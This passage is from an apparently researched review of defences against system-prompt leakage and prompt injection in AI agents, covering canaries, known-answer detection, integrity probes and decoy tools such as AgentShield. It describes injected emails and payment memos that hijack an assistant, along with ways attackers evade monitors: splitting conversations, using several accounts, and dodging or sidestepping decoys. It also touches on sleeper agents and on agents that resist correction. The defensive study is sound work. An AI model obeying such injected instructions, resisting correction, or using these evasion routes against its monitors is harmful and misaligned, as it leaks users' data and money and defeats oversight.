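Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each to study secrets that leak in pieces. An attacker tried to obtain a little more of a secret in four to eight of the turns. Exact matching detected none of the conversations, and a search for planted credentials detected 6%. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, detected 12%.

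Their own monitor keeps a running total. After each turn, a small model compares the output with the real secret and 16 false ones, and divides 100% of its confidence among the 17 candidates according to how well each fits. If the real secret receives a share $p$, the score for that turn works out as

$$\log_2(17p)$$

bits. If the output provides no clue, $p$ is 1/17 and the score is zero. If the output points clearly to the real secret, $p$ is close to 1 and the score approaches its maximum of 4.09 bits. The monitor adds up the scores and blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10, so it needs at least three turns however obvious the leak is. Chauhan and Revankar leave sudden leaks to the other detectors.

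The monitor detected 90% of the conversations, on average at the ninth turn, with no false blocks. With only 50 conversations, sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 79% to 96%. Most of the conversations it missed ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could exploit this by starting a new conversation whenever the total gets high, unless the operator carries the total over. The score is also a learned estimate, so it does not guarantee that less than 10 bits have leaked. A more serious gap for agents like Dana's is that the prototype checks the agent's replies but not the inputs to its tools, so a password in the text of an outgoing email could pass through unnoticed.

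*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for gradual extraction of system prompts in the user's questions. Its system, AdvGuard, links similar questions within a session, then uses a neural network to assess whether the pattern of links looks like an attack. One question about an assistant's guidelines or one request for more precise wording is innocent enough, but a long series of them is suspicious. In tests that included ordinary multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack and raised false alarms in 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless cases. It doesn't check the answers, so it cannot tell whether anything leaked. It also doesn't check instructions that arrive in a document or email, so it would miss the attack on Dana's assistant. An attacker might also evade it by dividing the questions among several accounts.

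### Statistical tests for leaked instructions

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, ask whether an answer looks as if the system prompt influenced it. Their software calculates how probable the model, with the system prompt in place, finds each token of the answer, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Call the average $M$. Beforehand, the operator collects many answers that the model gave with the system prompt and many that it gave without it, and estimates how often each value of $M$ occurs in the two groups. The test is the ratio

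$$\Lambda = \frac{g_{\text{with}}(M)}{g_{\text{without}}(M)}$$

where $g$ is the estimated density of $M$ in each group. A high ratio means that the answer looks more like those that depend on the prompt. The software treats an answer as a leak unless the ratio falls below a threshold. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold to let through 5% of leaks, so the 5% is a tolerated rate of misses and not a false-alarm rate. Since a useful answer normally follows the system prompt, a very strict test would also reject answers that do exactly what the operator wanted.

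After an alarm, PromptKeeper produces a new answer using a harmless substitute prompt of similar length, instead of refusing. Jiang and colleagues avoid refusals because an attacker can have the model repeat guesses about its instructions, and if the software blocks only the correct ones, each refusal confirms a guess. Comparing the output with the whole prompt has the same weakness. A random canary is much safer in this respect because nobody will guess a 16-digit string.

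Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 real system prompts and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored how many words the attacker's result shared with the real prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the larger model, Llama 3.1, the average was 56.3 with no defence and only slightly lower, 55.6, when the model was told to keep its instructions secret. With PromptKeeper it was 13.2, close to the 12.6 expected by chance, which was measured by running the model without a system prompt. A version that used embeddings to detect leaks did worse, at 25.7, partly because its embeddings handled languages other than English badly.

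PromptKeeper was less effective against attackers who asked ordinary questions and reconstructed the prompt from the answers. On the other model, Mistral, it reduced the overlap from 37.2 to 27.8, compared with 21.5 when there was no prompt to steal. These figures measure what attackers obtained, which depends on both detection and the replacement answers, so they do not give a detection rate.

A newer method, LeakGauge, tests the request before the model answers it. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" after the user's message. The software reads the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence, and a very small neural network converts these probabilities into a risk score. On 11 open models with between 8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC was at least 0.94, even when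 both the attacks and the system prompts were new to the detector. This result addresses one concern about the earlier probes, which researchers had tested only on small models.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the opening words of the real system prompt as the added text. That version scored 0.92 on English prompts but only 0.65 when they translated the prompts into Japanese. The sentence about disclosure scored 0.98 in Japanese, and it also held up better when the researchers trained the detector on requests for exact copies and tested it on requests for paraphrases. The detector seems to respond more to the disclosure of instructions than to their exact wording, which is why it avoids much of the trouble that text matching has with disguised output.

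LeakGauge still detects attempts rather than successful leaks. With its threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless requests, it caught 96.3% of attacks from a separate collection. If one request in a thousand were an attack, the operator would get about 52 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the model would have refused many of those attacks anyway.

### What an alarm proves and what silence proves

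When a search finds a random marker, the marker almost certainly came from the model's context. Similarly, Chauhan and Revankar found that a plain text search for planted credentials had a false-alarm rate of 0.00 on 1,000 harmless prompts, though it detected only 30% of single-turn attacks. But the marker may be the only thing that leaked. Pienaar and Anver demonstrate Rebuff with a request for the hexadecimal string alone, which raises the alarm without disclosing any instructions. Someone who has learned the marker from an earlier leak could also put it in a message and ask the assistant to repeat it. Vigil limits this problem by generating a new marker for each conversation. If the software holds back the answer until the search is complete, an alarm can mean that the answer contained the instructions but the recipient never saw them.

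The value of silence depends on the detection rate. Suppose an operator thinks there is a probability $p$ that a suspicious conversation contains a leak, and the canary detects a share $d$ of leaks with practically no false alarms. If there is no alarm, the probability of a leak is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10%, silence from the modified Rebuff check, with its 72% average detection rate, lowers the probability of a leak to 3%. Silence from the default Vigil check, which detected nothing, leaves it at 10%. These detection rates come from attacks that made no special effort to avoid a canary. An operator facing an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and plans around it, should therefore assume a lower $d$ and treat silence as weaker evidence that nothing leaked.

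Even a perfect search of a model's output would not prove that a secret is safe. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of a small open model, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of random numbers. They discarded every list containing the PIN, its digits in another order, or a number that differed from it by one digit. The PIN still slightly changed which numbers the model tended to choose, and from about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each out of 10,000 possibilities.

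The attack requires a copy of the model and a good idea of the wording around the secret. It worked much less well on two other models, recovering one of six PINs on one and none of six on the other. A PIN is also far shorter than a set of instructions. Still, the attack gives operators who use publicly available models a reason to follow Bhardwaj and colleagues' recommendation to keep credentials out of any context from which the model writes to outsiders.

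## Can a planted instruction reveal that a model has been hijacked?

A prompt canary detects only leaked text, so it would not be triggered if a stranger's email made Dana's assistant delete next week's appointments. A canary instruction, such as the order to begin every summary with "cedar", might catch this. Most of the research is on a version that tests each piece of outside text before the assistant reads it.

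### Known-answer detection

The idea appeared in an online post, and Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, tested it under the name known-answer detection. It works like this:

1. The defender chooses a secret key, say `MAPLE-5183`.
2. Software writes an instruction to repeat the key once while ignoring the text that follows, and adds the suspect text after it.
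3. It sends the result to a model, the detector. This can be the model that runs the assistant or a different one.
4. If the answer contains the key, the software passes the text to the assistant. If the key is missing, the software raises an alarm and holds the text back.

Write $s_k$ for the planted instruction with key $k$, $x$ for the suspect text, $g$ for the detector and $\oplus$ for joining two texts. The alarm goes off when

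$$k \notin g(s_k \oplus x)$$

Suppose a message in Dana's inbox says that the printer contract ends on 30 June and that Priya has the renewal form. Nothing in it conflicts with the planted instruction, so the detector returns the key, `MAPLE-5183`, and the message goes through. If a stranger adds a line telling the model to drop its task and translate a sentence into French, the detector may return a French sentence without the key. The software then flags the message. It can do this without identifying the stranger's goal or recognising the wording of the attack.

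Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the detector. They took texts from seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and inserted instructions for an attacker's task into them. The table gives results for two attacks. The first combines several tricks to make a model act as if its task has changed, and its figures are averages over seven injected tasks. The second only tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and the injected task is always to judge whether a text is positive or negative.

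| Source of the text | Missed, combined attack | Missed, "ignore" attack | False alarms on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 12% | 76% | 0% |
| Hate speech detection | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Judging positive or negative tone | 1% | 77% | 0% |
| Spam detection | 5% | 8% | 0% |
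| Summarisation | 3% | 40% | 0% |

The miss rates in the first column are impressively low, averaging under 4%. They cover all the contaminated texts, including those where the attack would have failed, but this makes little difference here because undefended GPT-4 gave roughly the answer the attacker wanted 85% to 88% of the time.

The alternatives did worse. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a text was safe to pass on, it caught every combined attack but rejected between 15% and 93% of clean texts, depending on the task. They also checked whether the model's final answer was a valid response to its task, but this missed every attack on grammar correction and summarisation, because software can't easily tell a valid summary from other prose.

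### The displacement assumption

The poor results in the "ignore" column come from an assumption behind the method. Known-answer detection assumes that an injected instruction displaces the planted one, so that a model which follows the attacker stops following the defender. But a model can follow both. There are four possible outcomes when the detector reads a contaminated text:

| Does it repeat the key? | Does it follow the injected instruction? | Result |
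|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Alarm, as intended |
| Yes | No | No alarm; the detector resisted the attack |
| No | No | Alarm; the detector refused or became confused |
| Yes | Yes | No alarm, although the attack worked on the detector |

The last row shows how this check can miss an attack. The email in Dana's inbox that asked for passwords told the assistant to search files and send a message before writing the summary. A detector that treats this as an extra request can repeat `MAPLE-5183` and then begin describing the search. Because the answer contains the key, the software passes the email to the assistant, which may also carry out both tasks.

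Liu and colleagues found that this happens in practice when they checked how GPT-4 handled the missed texts in its real task. In the grammar, tone and summarisation rows, where the "ignore" attack escaped most often, GPT-4 answered the attacker's question correctly for 90% to 92% of the missed texts. So most of these were working attacks, and Liu and colleagues conclude that such texts "do not overwrite the detection prompt".

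The harmless text around an injection can affect whether the injection is detected. In the simplest attack, which adds the injected instruction to the end of a text, GPT-4 missed 53% of the texts taken from the grammar task and none of those taken from duplicate sentence detection. The planted instruction and the injected task were the same in both cases. It is therefore hard to use results on some kinds of text to predict how well the method will work on others, such as office email.

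### When the detector and the assistant are different models

Many operators would prefer a small, cheap model as the detector. This adds a second assumption, that the detector and the assistant react to the same text in the same way. If an attacker writes the hidden instruction in a language that the assistant handles well and the detector handles badly, the detector can miss the instruction and repeat the key, while the assistant goes on to follow the instruction. A detector that is easier to hijack than the assistant may instead fail to repeat the key, which alerts the operator to an instruction that the assistant would have ignored.

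Using the same model for both jobs reduces this problem but does not remove it. The detector reads one email after a short instruction to repeat a key. The assistant reads the same email after a long system prompt, Dana's request and ten other messages. An instruction in the email may therefore hijack one but not the other.

The detector's job also conflicts with the assistant's. A good assistant ignores instructions from strangers, but the detector can raise an alarm only if those instructions stop it from repeating the key. Current models ignore most injected instructions, unlike the GPT-4 of 2023, so an ordinary current model would probably raise fewer alarms than GPT-4 did. Some of the attacks it missed would be harmless to an assistant running the same model, but not necessarily to one running a weaker model.

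### Training the detector against an attacker

*DataSentinel* (2025) responds to this conflict by training a model specifically to be a detector. During training, an attacker writes injected text meant to take control of a model but leave the key in the detector's answer. A defender adjusts the detector so that it repeats the key for clean text and omits it for the attacker's text. In effect, the defender deliberately makes the detector easier to hijack. This does little harm because the detector has no tools and its answer goes only to the software that looks for the key.

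Let $p_\theta(k \mid x)$ be the probability that a detector with parameters $\theta$ repeats the key after reading text $x$. Let $x_z$ be the same text with the attacker's addition $z$, and let $p(y \mid x_z)$ be the probability that a model under attack gives $y$, the answer the attacker wants. In simplified form, the attacker looks for

$$\max_z \; \log p_\theta(k \mid x_z) + \lambda \log p(y \mid x_z)$$

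where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the second aim gets. The first term rewards evasion and the second rewards success. Without the second term, the attacker could win by adding nothing at all. The defender then looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \log p_\theta(k \mid x_z) - \log p_\theta(k \mid x)$$

The first term trains the detector to omit the key when the text is contaminated, and the second trains it to repeat the key when the text is clean. Without the second term, a detector that never repeated the key would get a perfect score even though it blocked everything. Training alternates between improving the attacker's text against the current detector and updating the detector against the improved text.

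Training makes injected instructions displace the planted one, at least for attacks like those in the training data, so the defender no longer has to assume that they will. In its own tests, DataSentinel detected both existing attacks and attacks adapted to it, with very few errors on the tasks it covered. Its accuracy elsewhere depends on how closely an operator's texts and attackers resemble those in training.

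Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *PIArena* by running DataSentinel and seven other defences, with default settings, on question answering, summarisation, long documents and other tasks. Many earlier tests had injected artificial tasks, such as naming the world's longest river. Geng and colleagues instead injected phishing links, advertisements, false subscription-expiry notices and fake system errors, each adapted to the surrounding document. They found that defences could do well on some tasks and fail on others. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) likewise reports that trained detectors such as DataSentinel perform worse on types of prompt absent from their training.

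Adaptive attacks later defeated this family of detectors. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) reports detection rates as low as 0%.

Some attacks also contain no instruction for a detector to catch. Suppose Dana asks which account to use for a supplier's invoice, and a fraudulent email states the wrong account number. Nothing in the email could displace the detector's own instruction, so the detector would correctly repeat its key. Geng and colleagues point out that when the attacker's task coincides with the user's, prompt injection becomes disinformation. Better training for the detector can't solve this, because the assistant is doing what Dana asked, but with false information.

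### How defenders have responded

One response is to keep the key unpredictable. An early version of the paper by Liu and colleagues recommends a new random key for each test and calculates how well an attacker could guess it. If the key has $l$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$, the chance that a guess is wrong in at most $\theta$ positions (here a whole number, not the detector's parameters) is

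$$\sum_{i=0}^{\theta} \binom{l}{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{1}{V}\right)^{l-i}$$

For a key of five tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, the chance of guessing at least three positions correctly is about 4 in 10 trillion. Random keys are easy to generate, and there is no good reason not to use them. But the calculation covers only guessing, and a detector can fail in other ways.

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach* argues that the advantages adaptive tests give attackers are realistic, since operators often leave a detector unchanged and let outsiders query it repeatedly. An operator could change both habits, for example by limiting repeated attempts and not telling senders which messages the software blocked. This would slow down an attacker who learns by trial and error, but it would do less against one who has a copy of a publicly available detector.

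*AgentWatcher* (2026) looks for the injected instruction itself, without using a secret key. It gives a monitoring model the outside text and the assistant's response. The monitor is told to report an injected prompt even if the response correctly completes the user's task, and to treat any additional task as a sign of injection. This addresses the case where a model obeys both the user and the attacker. However, the monitor is still a language model that reads the attacker's words, so it could also be open to injection.

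*AlignSentinel* (2026) addresses a different weakness, false alarms on legitimate instructions. Ordinary email is full of instructions, such as a colleague's request to send the final headcount by noon. A detector trained to follow any instruction may omit its key for this message as readily as for an attack. AlignSentinel has a separate category for misaligned instructions, those that conflict with the model's task, so an instruction alone doesn't raise an alarm. It reports good results on a benchmark outside its training data, for instructions in both tool results and direct requests.

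False alarms matter more when an assistant reads many texts at once. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean messages, independently of each other, a request to summarize Dana's eleven unread messages would raise a false alarm about 10% of the time. Blocking the whole request would leave Dana without a summary, and an attacker could deliberately cause the same result by sending an obvious injection. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach* therefore aims to remove the malicious instructions and keep the rest of the text.

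Another group of defences checks the agent's actions against its task. These defences don't rely on the displacement assumption, because an extra action is visible even when the agent also finishes its work. *AgentShield* cites two examples of their drawbacks. Task Shield checks whether an agent stays on task and lets only 2.07% of attacks through, but it blocks about 30% of legitimate requests. MELON runs the agent a second time with key information hidden and compares its behaviour in the two runs. It catches most attacks, but it has a false-alarm rate of 9.28% and doubles the computation.

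### Checking the agent during a session

An integrity probe checks during a session whether the agent still follows its original instructions, whereas known-answer detection tests a particular text. The defender might ask the agent halfway through a task to repeat a key or make a small, harmless change to its work. A wrong response suggests that something in the context has overridden those instructions. The probe does not have to identify the text responsible, so it could in principle catch an attack spread over several messages that each look harmless.

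*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, uses two probes to check each request before a language model assesses the input's safety. The designers wanted to avoid relying on a safety model that the input might already have compromised. The software puts fresh random tokens into the model's context. One probe checks whether the model follows injected instructions instead of its own, and the other is a prompt canary. If either probe detects a problem, the software rejects the input.

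If the model returns an error, Springdrift treats the probe as inconclusive and lets the input continue to the next check. After three failures in a row, it warns the operator that the probe may not be working. This prevents a brief technical fault from shutting down the agent, but it also lets some inputs through to the next check untested.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes testing military agents with occasional orders to make minor adjustments, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly or reporting more often on a low-priority channel. The operator would check that the agent made each adjustment correctly and promptly. The orders must look like routine commands, since an agent that recognised the tests might obey them and resist real corrections. A wrong response could also show that the agent and the operator understand the situation differently. The paper predicts that an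 agent will begin ignoring minor corrections before it resists major ones. That is plausible for a gradual loss of control, but a hijacked agent could also obey every trivial order and resist only the one that conflicts with its new aim.

Probes based on general knowledge face the same difficulty. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a way to detect models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The software inserts two questions from a pool of ten, such as "What is 2+2?", into each prompt and compares the answers with four earlier answers the model gave in its normal state. It flags an answer whose embedding is too far from all four. This can expose a trigger that disrupts everything the model writes, but a model that writes sabotaged code and still answers these questions normally would pass. The software also runs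 a second test and raises an alarm if either test is positive, so the combined result does not show how much the questions contribute.

The evidence for integrity probes is therefore much weaker than that for known-answer detection. *Springdrift* and *The Controllability Trap* mainly offer designs. There is no trial in which researchers hijack agents partway through real tasks, run the probes at different points and count the successful attacks the probes catch.

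Timing would make a large difference in such a trial. Suppose a hijacking lasts for $h$ steps, a probe runs once every $m$ steps, and the probe notices a hijacked agent with probability $d$. If the hijacking starts at a random point and is no longer than the gap between probes, the chance of catching it is

$$\frac{h}{m}\,d$$

The attack on Dana's assistant needs two steps, a search and an outgoing email. With a probe every ten steps and a $d$ of 90%, the chance of catching it is 18%. Afterwards the assistant returns to the summary, and the next probe shows its original instructions in force. Periodic probes are better at detecting goal changes that last beyond a single input.

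The operator could instead run a probe before every action that might do damage, such as sending mail or deleting a file. The software could run the probe on a copy of the context to avoid interfering with the assistant's work. Probing before each such action removes most of the timing problem but requires an extra model call each time. The displacement assumption remains a problem, because an assistant that can search for passwords and still finish its summary can probably repeat a key as well. Decoy tools do not depend on that assumption, since they raise an alarm when the agent calls them.

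## Do fake tools and fake credentials catch agents that obey an injected instruction?

A hijacked assistant may finish Dana's summary and repeat a secret key correctly, but it must call a tool to send a file or move money. Decoy tools, which are fake functions in an agent's tool list, take advantage of this requirement.

### Early decoy tools

An early version of this idea appeared soon after OpenAI first let developers attach functions to a model. Neuse, in *Preventing prompt injections with Honeypot functions*, describes a service that takes the name of a country and returns the weather in its capital. The software first gives the name to a second agent that exists only for testing. A country name such as "Germany" should never lead to a function call. If the input instead tells the test agent to load a web address, the agent may try to, and the software then rejects the input before it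 reaches the real agent. The check would be useless for most of what Dana types, because a request to find the renewal form is a good reason to call a tool.

In 2025 Niv Rabin, a software architect at the security company CyberArk, built a prototype that put fake functions among an agent's real ones. *How CyberArk Protects AI Agents with Instruction Detectors and History-Aware Validation* (InfoQ, 2026) explains that these functions do nothing, but their descriptions match suspicious requests, such as attempts to probe the system's internals or obtain its system prompt. A model that receives such a request is therefore likely to select one.

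Rabin considers data from outside services and databases the real source of vulnerability, but CyberArk uses a different defence for that data, a language model that checks it for anything resembling an instruction. The model rereads earlier results together with each new one, because an attacker can split an instruction into pieces that look harmless separately. According to *AgentShield*, Rabin did not test the decoy prototype against indirect injection.

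Two open-source projects now offer ready-made decoy tools, but neither provides evidence that hijacked agents call them. Beelzebub's *Securing AI Agents with Honeypots* describes decoys that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The decoys have plausible names, `user-account-manager` and `system-log`, and return a success message with invented account details, so the result does not reveal that the call raised an alarm. Beelzebub expects few false alarms because nobody should need these tools. However, the real tools in its example include `get_user_info` and `search_audit_logs`, which seem to do much the same things. An agent responding to an innocent request for recent log entries could easily call the decoy instead.

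The other project is prompt-shield, the collection of detectors that Munirathinam maintains. Its five default decoys have names like `admin_shell` and `system_key_dump`. The alarm goes off when an agent calls a decoy or when a decoy's name appears in text the software scans. The text check could catch an attacker who tells the agent to avoid `admin_shell`, but it would also react to a colleague's email about how the decoys work. Munirathinam says that a call to a decoy identifies an attack with 100% precision, but nobody has measured this. The figure follows from the assumption that no harmless request leads to a call. Twenty unit tests show that the software recognises a decoy call in several formats, but not how often a hijacked agent makes one.

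### One bank transfer, three checks

Yassin Rassul and Tarik Rashid tested decoy tools against indirect injection in *AgentShield*. Their software checks each tool call in three ways before the tool runs:

- **Fake tools.** The tool list includes `export_all_user_data`, `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server` and `system_admin_console`. A call to any of them raises an alarm and returns an error.
- **Fake credentials.** The agent's environment contains a fake access key, administrator password, database login, internal web address and location of a login key. An alarm goes off if one of these values appears in the input to any tool.
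- **Permitted values.** The operator lists the account numbers, email domains and web addresses that the agent may use. Any other value raises an alarm.

The list of permitted values is an ordinary security control, not a decoy, and it would work just as well without the fake tools and credentials.

Suppose Dana's assistant can also make bank payments, and Dana asks it to send 50 dollars to Alice. The assistant reads recent transactions to find Alice's account number. A stranger has sent Dana a tiny payment, with an instruction in the description field to transfer 500 dollars to an account beginning DE89. The assistant obeys and prepares a call to the payment tool.

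The payment tool is real, so the fake-tool check finds nothing wrong. The inputs, an amount and an account number, match none of the fake credentials. But the account number is not on the operator's list, so the permitted-value check raises an alarm before the money leaves.

The decoys are more useful against other instructions. If the stranger asked for all of Dana's data, the assistant might call `export_all_user_data`. A request for passwords might lead it to find the fake administrator password and put it in an outgoing email, where the software would recognise it.

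### What the test found

Rassul and Rashid used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents for banking, messaging, travel and office work. They wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mix of English and Kurdish. Some asked for money or private data, and others hid the instruction with invisible characters or look-alike letters. The main test used 128 of the prompts in each of the four environments, for 512 runs per model. The other 48 tested the defence against attackers who know about it.

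| Model | Attacks that succeed with no defence | Alarms, as a share of all attempts | Calls to fake tools | Permitted-value alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.2% | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

Detection rates are much higher for successful attacks alone, at 117 of 129 (90.7%) on GPT-4o-mini and 125 of 125 on GPT-5-mini. The other two models had too few successful attacks to calculate a useful rate.

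The two measures can differ this much because most attempts fail. If a share $s$ of attempts succeeds, and the software detects a share $d_s$ of successful attacks and $d_f$ of failed ones, the detection rate over all attempts is

$$s\,d_s + (1-s)\,d_f$$

On GPT-4o-mini, alarms went off in 35.6% of 512 runs, or about 182. Successful attacks triggered 117 of these alarms, and the other 65 or so came from the 383 failed attempts, about one in six of which raised an alarm. A model that resists more attacks has a lower $s$, which usually lowers the overall alarm rate even if the decoys work as well as before. Comparing two systems by that rate is therefore fair only if they faced the same attacks on the same model.

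Monitoring actions has a clear advantage when attackers use languages that text detectors handle badly. In Rassul and Rashid's tests, a text classifier from ProtectAI wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless English inputs, but 75% of Arabic ones and 97.5% of Kurdish ones. A classifier from Meta avoided false alarms but caught only about 1% of attacks in each of the three languages. AgentShield doesn't read the text, but its alarm rate on GPT-4o-mini was still lower for Kurdish attack attempts (34.4%) than for English ones (45.3%), perhaps because the model correctly interpreted and followed fewer of the Kurdish instructions.

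### How much did the decoys contribute?

Permitted-value checks produced most of the alarms, firing 458 times across the four models, compared with 82 calls to fake tools. Agents running Llama 3.3 never called a fake tool in 512 runs. The headline detection rates therefore depend at least as much on a list of approved accounts and addresses as on deception.

Rassul and Rashid are less clear about whether the fake credentials fired in the standard tests. They write that they did not, because the benchmark's agents never open the files that contain them. The fake credentials did fire in separate attacks designed to steal credentials. Elsewhere, Rassul and Rashid write that only the fake credentials fired on Llama 3.3, although their table shows 105 permitted-value alarms for that model. On GPT-4o-mini, fake tools and permitted values explain at most 135 of the roughly 182 alarms, so the rest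 are unexplained if the fake credentials didn't fire.

Without a defence, about nine of the 512 attacks on Llama succeeded, but the permitted-value check fired 105 times. Some agents may have tried a forbidden payment or email without completing the attack, while others may have used an unlisted value for an innocent reason. Harmless runs on Llama could help to distinguish these cases, but Rassul and Rashid ran all 485 of their harmless tests on GPT-4o-mini, with no false alarms.

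The alarms may also have come mainly from environments where permitted values are easy to list. In an additional test covering only banking and messaging, Rassul and Rashid combined AgentShield with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model to ignore instructions inside it. Alarms went off in 71.9% of the 160 runs, twice the rate for GPT-4o-mini across all four environments. Spotlighting may have affected the result, but the difference suggests that travel and office work produced few alarms, either because attacks rarely had any effect there or because the checks rarely detected them. Dana's assistant does office work, so its operator would want to know which explanation is right.

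Rassul and Rashid gave their fake tools malicious names, such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, because an agent that hasn't been hijacked is very unlikely to call them by accident. But a hijacked agent with a working email tool doesn't need such a tool, and a model trained to avoid obvious harm might refuse to call it while obeying a polite request to forward a file. Plausible names like Beelzebub's might draw more calls from hijacked agents, but also more from agents that haven't been hijacked. No published test compares the two kinds of name on the same attacks.

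Rassul and Rashid also used calls to fake tools to label runs as hijacked automatically, then trained a classifier on the results. The classifier uses 30 features of an agent's behaviour, such as how many tools it called and whether it gathered data before changing anything. On new data it found 99.1% of the hijacked runs, with no false alarms on 525 harmless ones, and it also worked on models it had not seen in training. The test covers only hijackings that set off one of the three checks, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier also recognises hijacked agents that never touch a decoy, which would be its most valuable use.

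### The successes that do not add up

The 100% detection rate on GPT-5-mini is based on 125 successful attacks, but when Rassul and Rashid ran the same model without AgentShield, none of the 512 attacks succeeded. The discrepancy is smaller for GPT-4o-mini, where about 51 attacks (10%) succeeded without AgentShield but the detection rate is based on 129. Rassul and Rashid do not explain either discrepancy.

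Rassul and Rashid may have used two definitions of success. AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed the attacker's task, but for the detection rates they may have counted any run in which the agent began to follow the injected instruction. If a payment to an unlisted account was enough to count as a success, almost every success would raise an alarm by definition, and a rate near 100% would be very weak evidence of how well the system catches other attacks.

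AgentShield may also have changed what the agents did. A longer tool list with three alarming names could make a model more suspicious, or it could give an attack a target it would not otherwise have had. Researchers could test this by running the same attacks on the same agents with and without the decoys. *Optional Traps*, which studies AI agents as attackers, notes that few studies of decoys include such a comparison.

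Until somebody explains the difference, 117 out of 129 is more informative than 125 out of 125, because GPT-4o-mini obeyed some attacks in both sets of runs. Sampling uncertainty alone gives the first rate a range of roughly 84% to 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the prompts are translations of one another rather than separate attacks.

### Attackers who know about the decoys

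For the adaptive test, Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 prompts for attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Some knew only that the agent had a defence, some knew the names of the fake tools, and some knew how all three checks worked. Rassul and Rashid planned 1,728 runs, with each prompt run three times in each of three languages on each of the four models, but their results cover 1,722.

| Model | Runs | Successful attacks | Successful attacks missed | Calls to fake tools |
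|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | none to miss | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 5 (29.4%) | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 2 (8.3%) | 16 |

No attack on the two commercial models evaded detection, but the only evidence for this is 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. A detector that catches 93% of attacks would have about a 4% chance of catching all 43, assuming the attacks were independent. Rassul and Rashid write that GPT-5-mini refused every attack before it could do anything, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 52 calls to fake tools.

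Some of the attacks also seem unrealistic. In one, an attacker who knows only that a defence exists tells the agent to finish its task and also run the fake tool `export_all_user_data`. Such an attacker would not know the tool's name, and one who knew it was fake would have no reason to ask for it. Other attacks in the test are more sensible. One tells the agent to avoid the fake tool and send an email with a hidden recipient instead, and another suggests putting the data in a payment's memo field because the software checks account numbers.

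Rassul and Rashid report that agents called fake tools 87 times even though the attacker had warned them that a tool was a trap. But 87 is also the total number of calls to fake tools in the adaptive test, which included attacks without a warning, so this figure does not show how often agents ignored a warning.

The seven misses had two causes. DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials into a password-change field that the software did not check, and Llama 3.3 sometimes added spaces to bank account numbers, which broke the exact comparison. If the software used a list of permitted values, the added spaces should have triggered an alarm, because the altered number would not be on the list. Perhaps the spaces prevented the software from recognising the text as an account number. It might instead have compared payments with the attackers' known account numbers, which no real operator would have. Rassul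 and Rashid consider both gaps easy to fix, but an operator copying the design would need to know which explanation is right.

### Approved tools and approved values

AgentShield cannot detect an attack that uses only real tools and permitted values, as Rassul and Rashid acknowledge. Suppose a thief has taken over the email account of a supplier whose domain is on the operator's list. The thief sends Dana a message with hidden text that asks for the staff salary file. The assistant finds the file and emails it to the supplier. AgentShield raises no alarm because the assistant called no fake tool, used no fake credential, and sent the file to a domain on the list. An instruction to delete next week's appointments might succeed in the same way.

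The operator could reduce this problem with a stricter list, for example by allowing the supplier's address only for messages about invoices. But each restriction makes Dana's ordinary work more likely to raise an alarm. Even the simple list will flag the first payment to any new supplier unless somebody updates it. Rassul and Rashid knew all 97 harmless tasks in the benchmark before they ran their false-alarm test, whereas an operator has to anticipate Dana's future requests.

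The tested models are also old, since OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek released them between July 2024 and August 2025. Rassul and Rashid tried to repeat the experiment on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, but less than 1% of its attacks succeeded, which left almost nothing to detect. Newer models may still be vulnerable to better attacks. In *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*, fatherlinux (2026) reports that two security researchers hijacked the coding agent Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, in about 60% to 80% of attempts. They led the agent through steps that each looked reasonable. An agent hijacked this way may never have a reason to look for a tool with an openly malicious name.

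The evidence for AgentShield still comes from its developers and a single benchmark. A useful replication would test current models against attacks that often succeed, so that the detection rate is based on hundreds of distinct successes. *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark for injection defences, is one place to start.

### Detectors that use no decoys

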